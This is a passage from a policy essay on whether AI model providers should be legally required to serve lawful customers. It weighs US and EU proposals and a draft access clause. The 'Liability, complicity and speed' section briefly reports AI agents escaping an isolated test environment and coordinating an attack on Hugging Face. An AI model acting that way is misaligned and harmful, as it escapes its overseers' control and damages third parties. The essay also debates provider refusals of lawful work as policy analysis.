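Some groups want no duty to serve. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit*, a set of model bills for state legislators, would let "consumers and the marketplace decide which products win". One of its bills, the Right to Compute Act, would require a government to show a compelling reason before restricting the lawful use of privately owned computers. A gun shop could then run an open-weight model with little fear of state restrictions, but it would have no claim against a provider that refused to serve it. Even Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, who objected strongly to Claude's refusal, proposes no statute. Blaze Media's *Claude shows the future* (2026) ends by asking AI companies to commit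 to "open access for lawful users".

A legislature could require only notice, reasons and an appeal. The federal bill with the most similar procedure is the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services (*AI AGENT Act*, discussion draft, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that major online platforms would have to admit users' AI agents, programs that shop or manage accounts on a person's behalf, on nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that denied access would have to report the denial to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the denial would be open to review. The bill could therefore give an AI company a right to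 enter an online shop without giving the shop any right to use the company's model.

Adding political belief to the grounds that civil rights law protects would make some refusals illegal. Texas legislators removed a section on political viewpoint from their 2025 AI bill. The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to hire an outside auditor every year to look for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, and to send the results to the FTC.

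The section on audits does not forbid the discrimination auditors would look for. A provider whose model refused every conservative could comply by commissioning the audit and reporting the result, although the FTC might use the report in a case under another law. The FTC would also decide which systems are high-risk, based on dangers in settings such as employment and law enforcement, so a model that designs websites might not qualify.

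Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that protected grounds are the wrong basis for access rights to digital services, because platforms usually block everyone's tools rather than one group's. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes AI agents and would benefit from the general right of access that the article proposes. The argument is convincing for a shopping site that blocks all agents, but it applies less well to Heartland, which Claude reportedly refused because of its views.

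Nobody seems to have introduced a bill that would make AI companies assess each customer's own risk, as the OCC's abandoned 2021 rule would have required of large banks. One federal draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, instead names a specific group of customers, the people who maintain critical open-source software. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the draft's section on supporting these maintainers would require large AI developers to give them access to their models. The duty would expire after three years. Cato complains that the draft doesn't define access, and thinks that a duty to provide it free of charge would be "significant government overreach". Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill Obernolte and Trahan later introduced covers only the draft's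 part on audits and transparency reports.

The blogger vrypan argues for full common carriage by comparing AI to the telephone network. Telephone companies recovered huge investments by charging for calls, but they could not decide who made lawful calls or what services people built on the network. vrypan would extend this freedom to distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. Prices would probably rise, because a provider selling below cost would be subsidising its future competitors.

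vrypan's proposal protects what customers do with the answers they have bought, but it doesn't clearly require the model to answer. Read literally, it would let a gun shop use a rifle advertisement however it liked if the model agreed to write one. A full duty would have to cover every lawful request as well.

The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted mainly protects customers that compete with a provider. Of the five customers, only the security firm is likely to compete with one. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a short account of the rule, includes an exception for security risks. Ramzanali made the argument to a Senate committee in July. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) also asks the government to require companies to test models for safety before release and to reduce the risks they find. Ramzanali evidently thinks equal access and safety limits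 can coexist.

State legislatures show less sign of interest. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. The consumer protection bills it lists mostly concern chatbots, fake images and automated pricing, and none would require an AI company to accept a customer.

### Notice and reasons in the European Union

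The European Union has two laws that make online companies explain some refusals, but neither clearly covers the sale of access to a model.

The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they remove a user's material or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. They must state the facts, the rule they relied on and whether they used automated means. Online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not use software alone to decide them. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

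A chat service stores its users' conversations, so it may well count as a hosting service. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Act, which suggests that it thinks the Act covers at least some of its business. But private chats aren't distributed to the public, so the complaint rules fit them badly, and an API that only returns answers may not be a hosting service. The duty to give reasons applies to material that the user supplied, so it would not help a gun shop that a provider turned away at sign-up. It probably doesn't cover a model's refusal to write something either.

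The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects companies that reach consumers through marketplaces, app stores and similar services. Such a platform must usually give a business reasons and 30 days' notice before ending its service, and all but the smallest must run a free complaints system. When a gun shop buys access to a model, the provider isn't connecting the shop with consumers, so the regulation doesn't apply. But it could apply to a shopping feature inside a chat service. An adult retailer might have a right to reasons if OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's shopping results, but not if OpenAI closed its API account. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws overlap with much of it.

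A legislature that wanted these duties to bind model providers would have to name the providers in the law. In the United States, it is also unsettled whether the First Amendment allows a state to require an explanation for each refusal.

### How the five customers would fare

The table assumes that the law on protected grounds adds political belief and nothing else, and that common carriage covers every lawful request.

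| Customer | No duty | Notice, reasons and appeal | Political belief protected | Individual risk assessment | Full common carriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun retailer | Must find a willing provider | Learns which rule excludes it | No help | Gets an account, perhaps not the advertisement | Gets the advertisement |
| Climate-sceptic group | Must try another model | Learns why, if single refusals count | Gets the design if its view counts as political | Little help, as it already has an account | Gets the design |
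| Adult content company | Must find a willing provider | Learns which rule excludes it | No help | Gets help with billing, perhaps not the stories | Gets both, where lawful |
| Security-testing firm | Must wait or go elsewhere | Learns that its age is the problem | No help | Gets a hearing and may win | May lose, if the provider withdraws the model |
| Foreign-owned subsidiary | Must use another model | Learns little that is new | No help | Gets the ordinary model, unless the law excludes foreign owners | Gets the ordinary model, unless the law excludes foreign owners |

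A ban on political discrimination would not protect the gun retailer, even though guns are one of the most political subjects in the United States. Selling rifles is a trade rather than a belief, and the owner may have no interest in politics. A gun rights group would have a much better claim, so the law could protect people who campaign for gun shops but not the shops themselves. A legislature could fix this by protecting "lawful business activities", as the 2025 executive order on banking does, but it would then need safety exceptions much like those in the bank model.

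The climate-sceptic group's outcome depends on whether a view about the climate is political. In 2009 a British appeal tribunal held that belief in man-made climate change could qualify for protection as a philosophical belief. A sceptic would presumably ask for the same treatment, and the provider would reply that its model was responding to a factual error. A rule based on the OCC's rule for banks would do little for this group, because the OCC's rule concerned access to services and the group already has an account. The group needs a rule about how the AI model behaves.

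Full common carriage, the most demanding rule on the list, could leave the security firm worse off. Vetting means turning away some applicants who have done nothing wrong, and a strict duty to serve all comers would forbid that. The provider would then have to offer its unrestricted model either to everyone who claims a lawful purpose, including criminals who are lying, or to nobody, and it would probably choose nobody. A duty to give reasons would be a small burden on the provider and might help the firm more, because the firm would know to reapply in four months.

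The accountants in Singapore have a strong case under individual assessment, because a spreadsheet poses almost no danger whoever owns the firm. Under vrypan's version of common carriage, the Chinese parent could use its subsidiary to buy answers in bulk and train a competing model. Congress would very likely exclude companies controlled by foreign adversaries, as Ramzanali and Rajan's draft does, and the accountants would then be refused under every rule.

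A story from the adult content company may be legal in California but illegal in another country where the provider does business, so a common carriage statute would have to specify which country's law determines what is lawful.

The results under "no duty" are better than they look for the gun retailer and the adult content company, because each may find a large provider under current usage policies if the models follow those policies.

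### A bank-style clause for AI

The bank model seems the most promising of these rules for a customer that a provider rejects because of its trade, since it leaves room for safety. In plain words, a clause for AI might read:

1. This law binds companies that earn more than $500 million a year from selling access to general-purpose AI models, including models that others developed.
2. A company may refuse a lawful business that has proved its identity, or give it worse service, only because of non-payment, lack of capacity, a legal prohibition, or a serious risk of crime or physical harm.
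3. It must judge that risk from the customer's own conduct and intended use, and not from its industry, opinions or owners.
4. Damage to reputation and pressure from staff, investors or other customers are not grounds for refusal.
5. The company must record its reason at the time, tell the customer, and prove the reason if the customer complains. It may show sensitive evidence to the reviewer alone.
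6. A single refusal by a model is not a breach. A pattern of declining work for one kind of customer that the model does for others is a breach if the company knows of it and does not correct it within 60 days.
7. A company may limit a dangerous capability, or reserve it for vetted users, if it acts in good faith to prevent serious harm, records its evidence and reviews the limit every six months.
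8. A company may not make its customers drop a lawful business that it could not refuse itself.
9. Government agencies may not use this law to demand service.

The $500 million threshold has some precedent. Cato reports that the Great American AI Act uses the same figure for large developers, and Blackburn's draft gives it as an example of a threshold the FTC might set for some duties. Counting only revenue from AI excludes a supermarket chain that runs a chatbot. The threshold also exempts small providers with strong values, such as a religious company that won't serve adult publishers. But it would also exempt a small company that was the only seller of a specialised model, and its customers might depend on it more than the gun shop depends on Anthropic.

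Under the permitted grounds, the gun retailer gets an account and help with payroll and stock lists. It might not get the advertisement, because if the model won't promote rifles for anyone, the provider isn't denying gun shops a service it gives others. A legislature could require the advertisement too, but the constitutional objection is strongest when the law compels a provider to have its model write a message.

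The provider bears the burden of proof because it holds the evidence. It has to produce a reason it wrote down at the time, and a refusal with no record fails. The reviewer should ask only whether a careful company could have reached that decision on the evidence it had. If the test were whether the reviewer would have done the same, a civil servant would in effect be making the company's safety decisions.

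Requiring proof of identity keeps the work of reviewing appeals manageable. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and reviewing them at an hour each would have occupied about 470 full-time reviewers. Many of the banned accounts presumably belong to spammers who couldn't prove that they run a business. But the requirement also means that the clause doesn't protect private individuals.

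A regulator could look for a pattern of refusals by sending a model the same web design request 50 times for a climate-sceptic group and 50 times for an environmental group. Suppose the model refused the climate-sceptic group six times and the environmental group once. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in nine. With 200 requests for each group, the same refusal rates (24 and 4 refusals) would be very hard to attribute to chance. The test is cheap, but someone would have to repeat it after each major change to the model.

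The safety exception protects a provider that limits access to vetted customers, but the security firm can still argue that refusing it for being less than a year old is not a judgement of its own conduct. The exception is best read as letting a provider sort applications by fixed criteria, as long as it then considers other evidence from firms that fail them. The firm could offer its testers' certificates and client references. The provider could still refuse, and the good-faith standard would protect an honest decision that later proved too cautious.

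### How a provider could evade the clause

A provider that disliked gun shops could write a risk standard that only gun shops fail. It might demand $10 million of liability insurance from any business that sells products capable of killing people. The rule would look impartial and the provider could document every refusal, so a reviewer would need the power to ask whether the insurance requirement was related to the risk of supplying a stock list.

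The provider could also present a moral or political objection as a safety measure, for example by arguing that climate misinformation leads to physical harm, which is loosely true. The clause would work better if it defined serious harm as specific dangers, such as weapons that can kill many people, attacks on computer systems and direct help with violence. The model could still decline to write false statements, as long as it did so for everyone.

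Delay is harder to prevent because an application can sit in a queue for months without anyone refusing it. A shop that needs advertising for the hunting season will give up waiting. A deadline of ten business days, as in the European rule on basic bank accounts, would suit ordinary AI accounts, but it would be too short for the riskiest models because a hurried reviewer might approve the wrong applicant.

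Degraded service is harder still to detect. The provider could answer the climate-sceptic group's requests with dull, incomplete work, which a test that counts refusals would miss. A regulator would have to compare the quality of the work, and graders disagree about quality much more than about whether a model refused.

### Liability, complicity and speed

Providers would object that the clause makes them serve customers whose crimes they may have to pay for. Blackburn's draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to their users, and would make AI developers liable for some harm to businesses and consumers. A company subject to both liability rules and an access clause could be sued by a security firm for refusing it service, or by a hospital that the firm's staff hacked after the company gave them access.

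Supporters can offer AI providers the bargain telephone companies once had, which was immunity in return for service. Full immunity would be too generous to an AI company, because a hacked hospital might have no one to sue who could pay, and the provider would have less reason to watch for misuse. A narrower immunity would cover the decision to accept the firm as a customer but not what the model then did. The provider could still be liable, for example, if its model wrote the attack after obvious warning signs.

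The clause would also make people contribute to businesses they consider wrong. An engineer who thinks pornography exploits women would be helping to run a service that a pornographer uses. Supporters would say that the duty falls on a large company, that hardly any employee will deal with the customer, and that the company can still criticise the industry in public. This reply is convincing for billing and payroll but weaker for explicit stories, because the engineer's work on the model helps produce the text. Allowing the model to decline such stories for every customer would meet much of the objection, but the adult content company would then not get the service it most wanted.

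A legal duty could also slow a provider's response to a new threat. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate it. The attack suggests that a provider may need to restrict a capability immediately, with no time to assess customers one by one. It is not evidence against serving any particular customer, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

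The clause allows this, since the provider can impose the limit first and review it later. Supporters could add that a written record of the evidence would help the provider's engineers. But the provider's lawyers might hesitate to approve a broad restriction if hundreds of customers could challenge it, and even a day's delay might matter. A rule that no customer can challenge an emergency limit during its first 30 days would remove most of their reason to hesitate. It would also let a provider cut off an honest customer for a month, which could seriously harm a coding start-up.

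### Who would control the regulator

The clause lets a regulator decide whether a company's reasons are good enough. An official could abuse that power without ever ruling against anyone, because an investigation is itself a burden. An official who wanted a provider to stop criticising the government, or to make its chatbot more favourable to the president, could open one inquiry after another into its refusals to serve customers and hint that they would end if the company cooperated.

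Recent events make this worry realistic. A Missouri attorney general has already pursued AI companies over how their chatbots ranked presidents. National Law Review asks whether a new administration could use the political-bias audits in Blackburn's draft as a weapon. President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, so giving enforcement to a bipartisan commission may not keep it independent. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*.

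Companies can also influence regulators for their own ends. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the June export order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, followed a tip from Amazon. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells its own models. It may have been reporting a genuine danger, but an access regulator would receive many such reports from companies with something to gain. Large providers could also afford to lobby for detailed standards that smaller competitors would struggle to meet once they grew past the threshold.

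One safeguard is to have outside auditors test the models and examine the files. The Cato Institute similarly argues that the auditors in the Great American AI Act could stop a government from using unfounded safety claims against companies it dislikes. But the government would license those auditors, and Cato worries that the licensing system could be captured.

Letting customers go straight to court would also weaken the regulator's control, since an official could neither start nor stop a case. The drawback is opportunistic lawsuits. Under a statute that set a fixed sum per offence, for example, Robert White claimed a penalty for each visit to Block's website. Customers would have less reason to seek repeated refusals if they could win only their actual losses and an order for service.

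Supporters of a duty can fairly say that officials already pressure AI companies without an access law, as Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 showed. A statute listing the permitted grounds for refusal would at least give a company something to cite when an official privately urged it to drop a customer. It would protect a company less from an official who wanted it to accept a customer, because the official could use the statute to threaten legal action.
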